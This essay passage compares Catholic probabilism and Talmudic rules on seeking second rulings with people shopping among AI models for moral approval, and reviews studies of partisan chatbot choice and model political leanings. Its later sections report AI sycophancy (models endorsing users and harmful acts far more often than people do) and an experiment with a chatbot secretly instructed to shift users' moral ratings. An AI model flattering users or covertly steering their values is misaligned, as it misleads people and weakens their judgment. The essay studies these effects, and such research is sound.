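Even a pope's ruling did not always settle a question. Three popes had ruled that monks who vowed to keep a Lenten diet for life were still bound by the vow if they became bishops. Diana replied that the popes had followed a probable opinion, and that the opposite opinion could be probable too. On this reasoning, a stricter authority only adds another opinion to choose from.

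A satirist picks the worst examples, and Pascal's Jesuit is fictional. Pope Alexander VII condemned the letters in 1657. But within 25 years, the papacy had also condemned some of the opinions that Pascal mocked.

### What the popes ruled out

In 1665 Alexander VII condemned the claim that a modern author's published opinion counts as probable unless the Holy See is known to have rejected it. In March 1679, under Innocent XI, the Holy Office condemned 65 more propositions. Most were specific, as the English text in *Denzinger EN 1980*, part of a standard collection of Church documents, shows. One allowed servants to steal secretly from their masters if they thought their wages too low. Another allowed a man to kill a thief to save a single gold piece. Two closely match opinions that Pascal had quoted: the one about seeking occasions of sin, and one claiming that hardly anyone, even a king,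 has surplus wealth to give to the poor.

The third proposition, the most general, held that people always act prudently if they rely on probability, "however slight", whether it comes from reasons or from authority. The decree also rejected the view that a judge may decide a case by the less probable opinion.

The decree's third proposition concerns slight support, whereas Medina's rule requires an opinion to be probable in its own right. Henricus de Sancto Ignatio, an opponent of probabilism, therefore went too far when he claimed in a chapter title of *Ethica Amoris* (1709) that the decree had overturned the doctrine's main foundations. Innocent did prefer a stricter rule. In 1680 he ordered the head of the Jesuits to let members argue for probabiliorism and against probabilism, but he did not forbid them to be probabilists. By 1690, when Alexander VIII condemned rigorism, the popes had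 rejected both extremes and left Catholics free to argue about the three systems in between.

Alphonsus Liguori, an Italian theologian whom the Church later made a saint, started as a probabiliorist, defended probabilism in 1749 and 1755, and adopted equiprobabilism in about 1762. He then held that a person may follow the lenient opinion if it has about as much support as the strict one, but not if the strict one is clearly better supported.

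Equiprobabilists also distinguish between doubt about whether a law exists and doubt about whether it has ended. Catholics were not allowed to eat meat on Fridays. If the evidence is evenly balanced, an equiprobabilist may eat meat late on Thursday night when unsure whether Friday has begun, but not late on Friday night when unsure whether it is over. A probabilist may eat meat in both cases. The Catholic Encyclopedia finds little practical difference between the two systems when the doubt is about whether a law exists. It also reports that the Holy See allowed Liguori's opinion to count as solidly probable on his authority alone, so a single author could still make an opinion solidly probable if he was eminent enough.

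### The defence of probabilism

Probabilists argued that a doubtful law does not bind. They reasoned that if learned people have good reasons to deny that a law forbids something, God or the Church has not made the law clear enough to oblige anyone. Equiprobabilists accepted this only for laws that are really in doubt, meaning that the reasons on each side are about equally strong. When the strict side is clearly stronger, they said, probabilists were assuming that the law was doubtful when they needed to prove it.

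Schuessler's defence starts from disagreement among experts. Theologians came to call an opinion probable only if a reasonable person could hold it. A person could therefore think a colleague mistaken but still reasonable, and a group could agree to act on an opinion that some members thought less likely to be true. The same idea protected penitents, who usually could not judge the arguments themselves. Without it, whether they had sinned might have depended on which priest heard their confession.

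The historian Stefania Tutino also rejects probabilism's reputation for moral decadence. According to UCLA's page on her book *Uncertainty in Post-Reformation Catholicism*, she argues that the doctrine helped Catholic theology cope with the Church's expansion into new places and cultures. Jesuits in Japan, for example, sent moral problems to the Spanish theologian Gabriel Vázquez, who had written his handbooks for Europe.

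Schuessler notes that the jurist Juan de Solórzano Pereira used probabilism to justify Spain's continued presence in the Americas, and that the theologian Diego de Avendaño used probable arguments to discuss whether enslaving Black Africans was legitimate, without reaching a clear answer. In both cases, if the lenient opinion was wrong, it harmed people other than those who had chosen it.

Probabilism had a limit that should have helped them. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia, a person may not rely on mere probability against someone else's established rights. For instance, someone who is unsure whether they have repaid a loan must pay at least a share proportional to the doubt. But this limit protects only people whose rights the theologians already recognise.

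Catholic doctrine also says that people who are morally certain an act is wrong may not rely on a theologian who allows it. People who are unsure must make a reasonable effort to resolve the doubt before relying on one, by considering both sides and consulting the available authorities. In some cases this means consulting more than one authority, and a person who stops at the first one who allows the act has not met the requirement.

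### No second ruling after a refusal

Jewish law seems at first to require the opposite. According to the Talmud (Avodah Zarah 7a), someone who asks a sage a question and is told that a thing is impure or forbidden may not ask another sage, who would declare it pure or permitted. Talmudology's *Avodah Zara 7a ~ Shopping for a Psak* (a *psak* is a ruling) cites this alongside a parallel passage (Niddah 20b) that instead bars a sage from permitting what a colleague has already forbidden.

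Torah In Motion's *Avodah Zara 7* raises the question of why a tradition that values dissent so highly would forbid a second opinion. The Talmud elsewhere praises the school of Hillel for teaching its rivals' views before its own. The Jewish Press (2025) summarises three medieval explanations for the ban. Rashi thought that a contradictory ruling would dishonour the first sage. The Ran, Nissim of Girona, added that people might think there were two Torahs. The Ritva, Yom Tov of Seville, held that the first sage's ruling itself makes the thing forbidden, and that it stays forbidden unless the ruling plainly contradicts an explicit law in the Talmud.

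These reasons lead to different results when the first sage permits something. Rashi's reason applies to both strict and lenient rulings, since contradicting either would dishonour the sage. For the Ritva, a permission does not give the thing a forbidden status, so a second sage may still dispute the ruling. On his view, people may ask a second sage to check an approval for mistakes but usually not a refusal, whereas a forum shopper asks again after a refusal and stops at an approval.

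The Tosafot, a group of medieval commentators mostly from France and Germany, relaxed the rule. Greene (2025), in *Don’t go shopping for the answer you want TB Avodah Zarah 7*, explains that they allowed a person to ask again after telling the second sage about the first ruling. This lets an honest questioner correct a mistake. The second sage knows that a competent colleague has already said no, and can ask for that colleague's reasons and answer them. If the questioner hides the first ruling, the second sage decides with less information.

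Even the strict version restrains only people who don't already know which adviser will say yes. In the earlier example of five independent advisers, it would cut such a person's chance of getting permission from 83 to 30 percent, because the first refusal would be final. But a user of AI models may already know which one will give permission and ask it first, in which case the rule would never apply.

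### The wicked person and the fool

Another Talmudic passage (Eruvin 6b) deals with people who choose a different authority for each question. It concerns the schools of Hillel and Shammai, which disagreed about many points of law in the first century. In Sefaria's translation of *Eruvin*, a person who adopts the leniencies of both schools is wicked, and one who adopts the stringencies of both is the fool who "walks in darkness" (Ecclesiastes 2:14). According to the passage, people should follow one school in both its leniencies and its stringencies.

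The passage also states that the law always follows Hillel, which seems to conflict with letting anyone choose Shammai. The Talmud offers several solutions. One is that people were free to choose until a heavenly voice declared in favour of Hillel. Another extends the rule to any two sages who disagree as the two schools did, so that it would still apply after their dispute was over.

The passage condemns people who always choose leniency, but it also calls a person who is strict about everything a fool, which is harder to understand. Newman (2013), in *Eruvin 2*, gives Rashi's explanation that the passage concerns a single disagreement with two consequences, one strict and one lenient, so someone who is strict about both is contradicting themselves.

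The Talmud's own example (Eruvin 7a) is a spine with one vertebra missing. The school of Shammai still counts it as a whole spine, and the school of Hillel does not. A whole spine from a corpse makes everything under the same roof ritually impure, while an animal without a whole spine is unfit to eat:

| | Shammai: the spine is whole | Hillel: the spine is not whole |
|---|---|---|
| A human spine under the same roof | Spreads impurity (strict) | Does not (lenient) |
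| An animal with such a spine | Fit to eat (lenient) | Unfit to eat (strict) |

A person who takes both strict rulings, or both lenient ones, treats the spine as whole in one case and not whole in the other. The logical mistake is the same, but the person who takes the lenient rulings benefits from it, which may be why the passage uses a harsher word for that person.

The rule does not require a person to follow one authority in everything. People living around an alley in the Babylonian town of Nehardea followed the stringencies of two sages, Rav and Shmuel. All Daf's *Siman* reports that Rav Sheizvi limited the rule about stringencies to cases where the two positions contradict each other. If the same limit applies to leniencies, a person may follow one school's lenient view of spines and another's lenient view of something unrelated. This would still allow many of the combinations al-Shatibi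 objected to.

Probabilists had a similar rule. The Catholic Encyclopedia gives the example of a priest who is unsure whether Friday is over. He may not both eat meat on the grounds that Friday has probably ended and put off Compline, the last prayer of the day, on the grounds that Friday has probably not ended. Either opinion might excuse him on its own, but if he uses both, he is certain to break one of the two obligations.

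A person could make the same mistake with AI models. Suppose Model A classifies an offhand offer as a promise and Model B does not. A user wants to hold a friend to an offhand offer to lend a car, and to get out of their own equally offhand offer to help the friend move house. The user follows Model A about the car and Model B about the move. Following either model on both questions would have given the user only one of these outcomes.

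### What each adviser has to know

The rules regulate different things, and an adviser needs different information to apply them:

| Rule | What it regulates | What the adviser has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilism and its rivals | The quality of the opinion | The reasons for it and who accepts it |
| No second ruling after a refusal | The order of asking | Whether another adviser has already ruled |
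| No mixing of leniencies | Consistency across questions | Which other answers the person follows |

An AI model can judge whether a permissive view has solid support, as the Catholic rules require, without knowing whether the user has asked elsewhere. Its answer should be the same whether the user is asking for the first time or the fifth. These rules would stop a user from relying on a poorly supported view, but under probabilism the user could still choose whichever well-supported view they liked best.

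A model cannot enforce the ban on second rulings unless it learns about the first one. The Tosafot require the person asking to disclose the first ruling, since only that person is sure to know of it. In the Ritva's explanation, a second sage's permission would not change the status of something already forbidden, even if he gave it without knowing of the first ruling. But this explanation relies on the first sage's authority to make a thing forbidden, and an AI model has no such authority over its users.

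The rule against mixing leniencies is also mainly for the user to follow, but a model can apply part of it in a single answer. When Model A tells the user that the friend has promised to lend the car, it can add that the user's own "sure" was a promise too. The user can still ask Model B about the move, but will know that the two answers conflict.

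## Whether people choose AI models for their values

The jurists and rabbis wrote rules about choosing among authorities because they expected believers to be tempted. AI users may be tempted too, but the evidence on how they choose models is mostly about politics, and it is easy to read too much into it. Three claims need to be kept apart:

- People prefer models that share their views.
- People prefer models that approve of their conduct.
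- People take a question from one model to the next until a model approves.

Any of these can be true without the others. Someone who believes that lying is always wrong may prefer a model that agrees, even though it will condemn their own lies. Someone else may enjoy a model's approval without ever trying another model to get it.

### Models that share the user's politics

When given a choice of two fact-checking chatbots, most liberals and conservatives pick the one that matches their politics. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, asked 293 US adults to check eight political headlines with one of two chatbots. Both ran on GPT 5.1, but one searched left-leaning news outlets and the other right-leaning ones, and each had instructions to reflect the matching ideology. The menu listed only example outlets, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones for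 one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, and didn't mention ideology. Among liberals, 88.8 percent chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75.4 percent of moderates, while 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

More than a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning chatbot, so something besides political fit must have drawn them to it, perhaps the reputation of its outlets. Politics still made a very large difference, since liberals were 53 percentage points more likely than conservatives to choose that chatbot.

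The choice of chatbot had little effect on what people came to believe. In a companion experiment, 412 people used both chatbots, and a correct verdict usually moved their trust in a headline in the right direction, even when the chatbot was from the other side. Each chatbot correctly labelled at least four-fifths of both the true and the false headlines, so the two must usually have agreed. The choice would matter more on a moral question that divides AI models. The participants who chose a chatbot did so only once and had to keep it for all eight headlines, so they could not switch after an unwelcome verdict.

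He and colleagues also cite preliminary work by Renault, Mosleh and Rand on X, where users can tag either Grok or Perplexity, a more neutral chatbot, to check a claim. Republicans tended to pick Grok. Data from everyday use are hard to interpret because people of different parties also differ in other ways. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, conclude that partisan differences in AI use have more to do with skills and occupations than with political identity. They studied who uses AI, but the same could be true of which model people use.

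An experiment with well-known AI models found a smaller political difference than the one with news outlets. Heseltine and four colleagues reported it in a 2026 working paper, and *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. The 1,884 US participants rated answers from four AI systems, some seeing brand names and others neutral labels. They later chose a model for a task that paid them for accurate answers. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in an initial task and 19.9 points in the paid one.

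Törnberg and colleagues interpret these gaps by imagining two models, one that suits each party, and assuming that the parties mirror each other. A gap of *g* then means that each person picks the model that suits their party with probability (1 + *g*)/2. This probability is 55 percent in the initial task and 60 percent in the paid one, so four people in ten would still pick the other side's model when paid.

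The gap does not reveal how much people care about a model's politics. In the same simplified picture,

*g* = tanh(*αd*)

where *d* is half the political distance that users see between the two models, and *α* is how strongly they respond to it. If users see a small distance (*d* = 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1), the gap of 19.9 points implies an *α* of about 4. If they see twice that distance, it implies an *α* of about 2. People may care a great deal about slight differences, or care less and think that the brands are far apart.

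Participants earned money for accurate answers, which gave them a reason to pick the model they expected to be right, so many probably thought the model on their own side was more accurate. Some may have knowingly given up money to stay with their side, but the choices alone don't show which motive each person had. Choosing a model because it seems reliable is not forum shopping, even if the judgment is biased.

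Other evidence suggests that people trust a model more when it agrees with them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in the UK talk with a GPT-5 model for three to five minutes about a topic such as space exploration, higher taxes on the rich or experiments on animals. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against. Participants rated a model that shared their opinion as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. The effect was modest, with a participant's opinion explaining about 8 percent of the variation in trust when the model argued in favor and about 6 percent when it argued against.

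The participants thought that models that shared their views were more persuasive, but they changed their minds more after talking to a model that disagreed. Part of this larger change may be a statistical effect, because people who give a strong answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, whatever happens in between. If the rest of the change is real, people who choose a model that agrees with them are avoiding the conversations most likely to change their minds. However, Eder and colleagues assigned the models, so the participants' ratings show which models people like but not whether they would seek them out.

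*In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?* reports three studies of political conversations with ChatGPT, which show this difference within a single assistant. When people wrote their own prompts, they showed little sign of seeking support for their views. When they could choose among previews of ChatGPT's arguments, they selected more that agreed with them. An answer that contradicted their views also made them look harder for information supporting their side. This is the closest behavior to forum shopping in any of these studies. Chat assistants do not normally preview a rival's answer, so users who want one that agrees with them have to know where to find it.

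### Models that approve of the user's conduct

These experiments asked about public issues, and people who want agreement about taxes may not also want to be told that they treated a friend well. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) is more relevant to personal moral questions. Its 2,610 participants talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning changed how people saw the chatbot but did not reduce its influence on them. All the participants used the same model, so the experiment shows that approval affects people who receive it, but not that they would choose a model to get it. Research on sycophancy suggests that people give higher ratings to single replies that agree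 with them, but rating a reply takes less effort than leaving a familiar assistant for one that agrees more.

### Whether the brand reveals the values

People can choose a model for its values only if they have some idea of what those values are. Most users probably rely on a brand's reputation, which is sometimes wrong. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a test in which The Washington Post put political questions to six models, two of which had been promoted as alternatives to left-leaning AI. Elon Musk has promoted Grok as "anti-woke", and the social media platform Gab says it built its model, Arya, on Christian values and conservative principles. Half of Arya's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, a larger share than Claude's. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) gives the full results for four of the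 models:

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Both sides | Only right-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

GPT's 3 percent was a single answer, which implies about 30 answers per model. On that basis, Grok gave about 12 answers with only left-leaning arguments and 10 with only right-leaning ones. A difference of two answers is too small to show that Grok leans left, and a Republican who chose it over ChatGPT would have received far more right-leaning answers. Grok's reputation was therefore a fair guide to how it compared with its rivals but not to how conservative it was, while Arya's reputation was not a fair guide to either.

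*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) finds a similar pattern. It compares 41 models with about 60,000 respondents to a US election survey. When the models had to answer as voters, all of them fell on the Democratic side. Grok models were the most conservative on average, but the most conservative individual models in the voter test included two versions of Claude, the brand that Democrats favoured in the model-choice experiment. By contrast, *AI's Political Architecture* describes research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer in which Americans assessed how the main models of 2025 talked about politics and considered Grok the most left-wing.

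In another test, reported by October 2026, the party a model favored looked highly predictable from its brand. *AI也有政黨傾向？* ("Does AI Also Have Party Leanings?"; 林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes how the research studio Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 to search the web and name one candidate to vote for in each of 479 US races, without hedging. Convovo repeated each question three times. Among answers that named a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97 percent of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92 percent of the time.

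Few ordinary users would have seen this difference. Convovo used the developer interfaces, and the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. Even there, GPT refused 22 percent of the time and Grok 26 percent. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Grok's lean may also have come partly from its search results. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the results for 39 percent of its answers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's coverage. The Post and Convovo tested different versions of Grok on different tasks, so their results don't show whether Grok became more conservative between the two tests.

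Users cannot always learn a model's values by asking it. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, and Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer.

A model's answers can also shift towards the user's side, which blurs the differences between brands. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked the same election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts shortly before the midterms, twice with memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Some users therefore get slightly more agreeable answers without switching models, although a shift that small would seldom change an answer from no to yes.

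A model's political reputation is an even weaker guide to the moral advice it will give. A social conservative might choose Grok for its politics, hoping for strict advice about marriage or drugs, but Grok 4.2 refused almost nothing in the tests of models as agents.

### Loyalty to one model

In the model-choice experiment, 71 percent of participants returned to a model they had previously preferred. Random choice among the four models would have produced a rate of 25 percent. Törnberg and colleagues report the strength of people's tendency to return, which converts to a repeat rate of about 65 percent for participants who saw neutral labels and 77 percent for those who saw brand names. People may have returned out of habit, or because they thought the model was better, liked the brand or shared its politics.

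Loyalty of this kind is nearly the opposite of shopping. A shopper chooses a model to suit the question, while a loyal user keeps the same model and accepts its strict answers along with its lenient ones. Muslim jurists who condemned choosing the most lenient rulings from different schools of law did not object to people who followed one school throughout.

We can therefore learn very little about forum shopping from the difference between Democrats and Republicans. If all users took each awkward question to the model most likely to excuse them, Democrats and Republicans with the same problem would choose the same model, and there would be no partisan gap. There would be a large gap without any shopping if everyone stayed with the model closest to their own party.

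A high repeat rate does not rule out shopping either. The participants returned to a model for a task that rewarded accuracy. It had not told them that something they wanted to do was wrong. Suppose a person takes 19 questions to their usual model, but asks a more permissive one whether to tell a business partner about a hidden debt. Their repeat rate is 95 percent, though the question about the debt may matter more than the other 19 combined.

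### Asking until a model approves

Neither these studies nor the survey and interviews on the use of several assistants recorded anyone taking the same moral question to several models until one approved. Participants in the studies chose a model, went back to one or rated the one they were given. The claim that people shop for moral answers among AI models is therefore an inference from their access to several models, their liking for agreement and the way people have used human advisers. How often they do it is unknown.

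One company's records could not settle whether people choose models for their values. If a user asked ChatGPT whether it was all right to read a partner's messages and the conversation ended after an unwelcome answer, OpenAI could not see whether the user then asked Claude. A log study would need volunteers who share their dated conversations from every assistant they use. Researchers could then find moral questions that a person asked more than one model, and have raters judge what the person hoped to hear before the raters see the models' answers. People with the most embarrassing questions might not volunteer, so the study would probably undercount forum shopping.

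The most useful measure would be how much more likely people are to ask another model after an unwelcome verdict than after a welcome one. The difference is large for a shopper and zero for someone who always checks a moral verdict with a second model. The last verdict in each series would also help identify shoppers. In the earlier example of five independent advisers, a shopper's last verdict is a permission 83 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for someone who always asks three advisers, whatever they say.

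Logs could not fully show whether people ask again because an answer is unwelcome or because it is badly argued, since unwelcome answers might be worse on average. An experiment could separate the two by asking participants to describe a real but minor decision and say which option they wanted to take. A first model would argue for or against that option at random, with reasons of similar quality, and participants could then stop or consult up to four other models at a small cost. The researchers would record when participants stopped and, a few weeks later, what they had done. If 40 percent asked again after an unwelcome verdict and 25 percent after a welcome one, about 300 participants, fewer than a third as many as Eder and colleagues recruited, would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

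Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. Half of the participants could see a one-line preview of each model's verdict, as in the ChatGPT study, to test whether people shop more when they know where to find the answer they want. The study should also include people who hope a model will tell them not to do something, like the woman who wants permission to refuse her brother a loan. If they too keep asking until they get that answer, people are looking for the verdict that suits them, and a model known for strictness could attract shoppers too.

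## What choosing the answer does to a person's judgment and responsibility

Experiments on moral advice from AI give some idea of how shopping for answers might affect people. An AI's approval may keep influencing a person's judgment after the decision it was meant to settle. It may also tempt them to blame the AI if they turn out to have done wrong.

### Remembering the approval and forgetting the search

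Suppose a freelance designer has worked eight hours for a client and wants to bill for ten. Two AI models object, but a third says the bill is fair because the client got good value, so the designer stops asking and sends it. When the same question comes up with another client a month later, the designer may remember that an AI model approved but forget that two others objected and that the approval was the reason they stopped asking.

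The approval then seems to be stronger evidence than it was. In the earlier example of advisers who are right 70 percent of the time, one permission after two refusals leaves an undecided person only 30 percent confident that the act is acceptable. Remembering only the permission raises this to 70 percent. The error grows with repetition. Suppose the designer shops three times, looking for one permission among five new advisers each time. Someone who remembered how the three permissions were found would be only 63 percent confident. Remembering only the permissions would make the designer 93 percent confident, and the designer may then see no need to ask anybody.

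Researchers do not seem to have tested this kind of forgetting directly, but they have found that people overlook the influence of advice. In an experiment described in Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, 80 percent of participants said ChatGPT's statements had not affected their answers, although their answers tended to agree with the statements. People who do not notice that a verdict influenced them are unlikely to correct for how they got it.

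### What approval does to people in a conflict

The best evidence on how approving models affect their users comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and others that are now old. Given 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had been blamed by forum users for a quarrel, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time. They also endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned in 39 percent of cases, and the models' rate was apparently 48 percentage points higher.

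These rates leave out replies that did not clearly take a side. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice produced a reply that counted. This fits what van Nuenen found on Reddit's relationship forum. Human commenters used about five times as much language urging action as language validating feelings, while models used about four times as much validating language as language urging action. Many users therefore get comfort rather than permission. They may not notice the difference, since people in a study by Cheng and colleagues often took neutral replies as approval.

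Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel that was their own fault by the forum's standards, and read one reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers decided at random whether each person received approval or disapproval. The table shows how much approval changed people's average ratings, compared with disapproval:

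| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Three-quarters of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received approving ones. Approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may explain part of the effect.

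Participants rated approving replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and, in the live chat, were 13 percent more willing to return to the approving chatbot with similar questions. They often described the approving models as "objective" or "fair". Telling them that a reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence on them.

The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, so they do not show how much of the difference came from approval or from disapproval. This matters less for shopping, because a shopper replaces disapproval with approval. More importantly, the researchers assigned the advisers, whereas shoppers choose their own. Shoppers have often read some objections before they find approval, which might weaken its effect, but they also want it more, which might strengthen it.

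### Two weeks after a short conversation

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether such effects last. Their 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one example, a manager promotes a relative who does poor work. Participants then discussed four of the acts for five minutes each with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. After rating the other four acts, they chatted about harmless topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. These were the average ratings of the people who completed the follow-up:

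| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Harmless topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues found better evidence that the change lasted for two weeks than that it grew. They report larger effect sizes after two weeks and describe the influence as growing stronger, but the ratings at that point did not differ significantly from those just after the conversation.

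Even that is less certain than it looks, because the chatbot nearly always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. This drift could be mistaken for persuasion, so the researchers checked the acts that participants had not discussed. Ratings of those acts stayed about the same during the session, which suggests that the immediate effect was real. But over the next two weeks, ratings of undiscussed acts also drifted down if they had started above 5. Discussing any act for five minutes might also make people more moderate about it, whichever side the chatbot takes, and the chats about pets could not rule this out.

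The experiment shows that a short conversation can change moral ratings by between half a point and a little over one point on a nine-point scale, and that some of the change may last. However, the chatbot was much more directive than an ordinary assistant, since it was instructed to push in one direction and never admit it. Participants also judged other people's behaviour, so the experiment does not show that people become more lenient with themselves. Becoming more lenient about an act did not significantly change how much punishment participants thought it deserved.

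In one of four studies in *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), people decided moral dilemmas, received advice and then decided again. They were much less likely to keep their first decision when the advice opposed it. A person who has just received one model's approval might therefore lose confidence in it after asking another. A shopper who stops at the first approval ensures that the last opinion they hear is the one they wanted.

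### Why a chosen adviser does not excuse

People often defend a decision by saying that somebody advised it. This can work as an excuse, in which the person admits that the act was wrong but denies deserving full blame for it. If a pharmacist tells a parent that two medicines are safe together and the child falls ill, few people would blame the parent.

Al-Shatibi's objection to pursuing concessions suggests why this defence fails for a shopper. He was writing about obedience to religious law, so applying his reasoning to blame and to AI models is an inference:

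1. Advice excuses a wrong act only if the person did not control which verdict they would end up with.
2. A shopper did control this, either by picking an adviser for its answer or by asking until one approved.
3. So the advice does not excuse the shopper, who is as responsible for the act as if nobody had advised it.

The first step explains why it would matter if the parent had phoned one pharmacist after another until one said yes. The last pharmacist might be as qualified and sincere as the first, but the parent would have already decided and been looking for someone to agree. A parent who calls only one pharmacist, and would have accepted a no, lets the pharmacist decide.

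Users have different degrees of control over the verdict they get. A user who knows that a certain model will approve has complete control. A user who has to try models one by one has less, since all of them might refuse. A user who gets approval from the first model, but would have kept asking if it had refused, has as much control as one who had to search. That user's conversation looks exactly like an honest request for advice, and even the user may not be sure what they would have done.

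The conclusion may be too mild. The designer who read two objections to the bill had more warning than one who asked nobody, and so has less excuse for sending it.

It may also seem too harsh if the third model's answer contained a good argument. Suppose the client had agreed to a fixed price equal to ten hours' work, and the answer cited this. Then the bill was fair, and the designer does not need an excuse, however many models they asked. A probabilist would accept such an argument even if the objections had better support. On both views, however, the support for the opinion protects the designer, and a model's approval is not enough to show that this support exists.

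### Uncertainty, inexperience and invited reliance

The argument has to make an exception for people who are sincerely unsure. Suppose a woman must decide whether to move her father into a care home against his wishes. She consults three models and gets two answers against the move and one in favor. She follows the one in favor because it gives the most weight to the fires he has started in his kitchen, but she would have kept him at home if the objections had been stronger. The argument does not apply to her because she did not choose the answer for what it permitted.

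If the three answers leave her as unsure as before, she still has to act, and she can truthfully say that her advisers disagreed about a hard question. Because this excuse rests on the disagreement, it would work equally well if she kept her father at home and he got hurt. A shopper can use it too, but only by admitting that some of the advisers said no, and it is a poor excuse if nearly all of them did.

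Other users cannot tell good advisers from bad ones. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* explains that people tend to follow advisers who seem expert, though apparent expertise is not always a good guide. In experiments with a word game, players coached by top scorers did no better than players coached by low scorers. Someone who mistakes a flattering model for a wise one therefore has some excuse for trusting it. But users can notice that they kept asking until a model agreed, even if they know nothing about the models.

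They may still not understand why this matters. Many people would assume that a third opinion is as good as a first, without seeing that how they chose it makes it weaker evidence. This mistake reduces their blame somewhat, though more for a teenager asking about a quarrel than for a lawyer asking about a contract.

Companies can also invite people to rely on a model, for instance by advertising it as a wise counsellor and training it to please. If a user relies on it in good faith and gets bad advice, the user has a good excuse and the company is responsible. If a shopper picks the model because it pleases people, the company is still responsible, but so is the shopper, and no less than before. Blaming one party does not require blaming the other less. For example, a burglar is just as guilty when somebody else knowingly supplied the tools.

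A user who never decided to look for approval is harder to judge. Suppose someone brings an honest question to an agreeable model, likes the answer and comes back, as the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they would. After fifty conversations, this person has a permissive adviser but never chose it for being permissive. At first they have the same excuse as anyone who trusted bad advice. They lose that excuse once they notice, or could easily have noticed, that the model never objects to anything they do.

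### Advice and delegation as excuses in experiments

It is hard to tell whether people follow AI advice because it gives them an excuse. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others (*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, later published as *Justification optional*). Each person first read advice for or against pushing, with or without an argument. ChatGPT wrote all the advice, but half of the conditions attributed it to a "moral advisor" instead.

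When ChatGPT gave an argument, 70 percent of those it advised to push thought pushing was right, compared with 27 percent of those it advised not to push. Without an argument, the figures were 77 and 23 percent. The supposed human adviser had about the same influence, and arguments made no significant difference with either adviser.

Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma, regardless of who gives it or whether it comes with reasons. Their results fit this explanation but do not test it, because the researchers did not ask whether the advice made participants feel relieved or less responsible. Participants may instead have treated any confident answer as evidence about a question they found difficult.

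The participants also rated how plausible the advice was, on a scale from 0 to 6. Those who followed advice that came with an argument rated it 4.31 on average if they thought it came from ChatGPT and 3.79 if they thought it came from a moral adviser, although the text was the same. Krügel and colleagues think that people who could not appeal to ChatGPT's authority persuaded themselves that its advice was sound. Alternatively, people may expect less of a chatbot and rate its advice more generously. If Krügel and colleagues are right, shoppers may sincerely believe that a model's reasons convinced them when they only wanted its approval.

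Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found similar results with everyday dilemmas. One was whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding that it would fetch $300 online. In one study, 490 people first used a chatbot that gave either sensible advice or absurd advice, such as daily interpretive dance to fix a group project. Its later advice about the dilemma was equally persuasive either way. In another study, recommendations without reasons were as persuasive as those with good reasons, though patently bad reasons may have made recommendations less persuasive.

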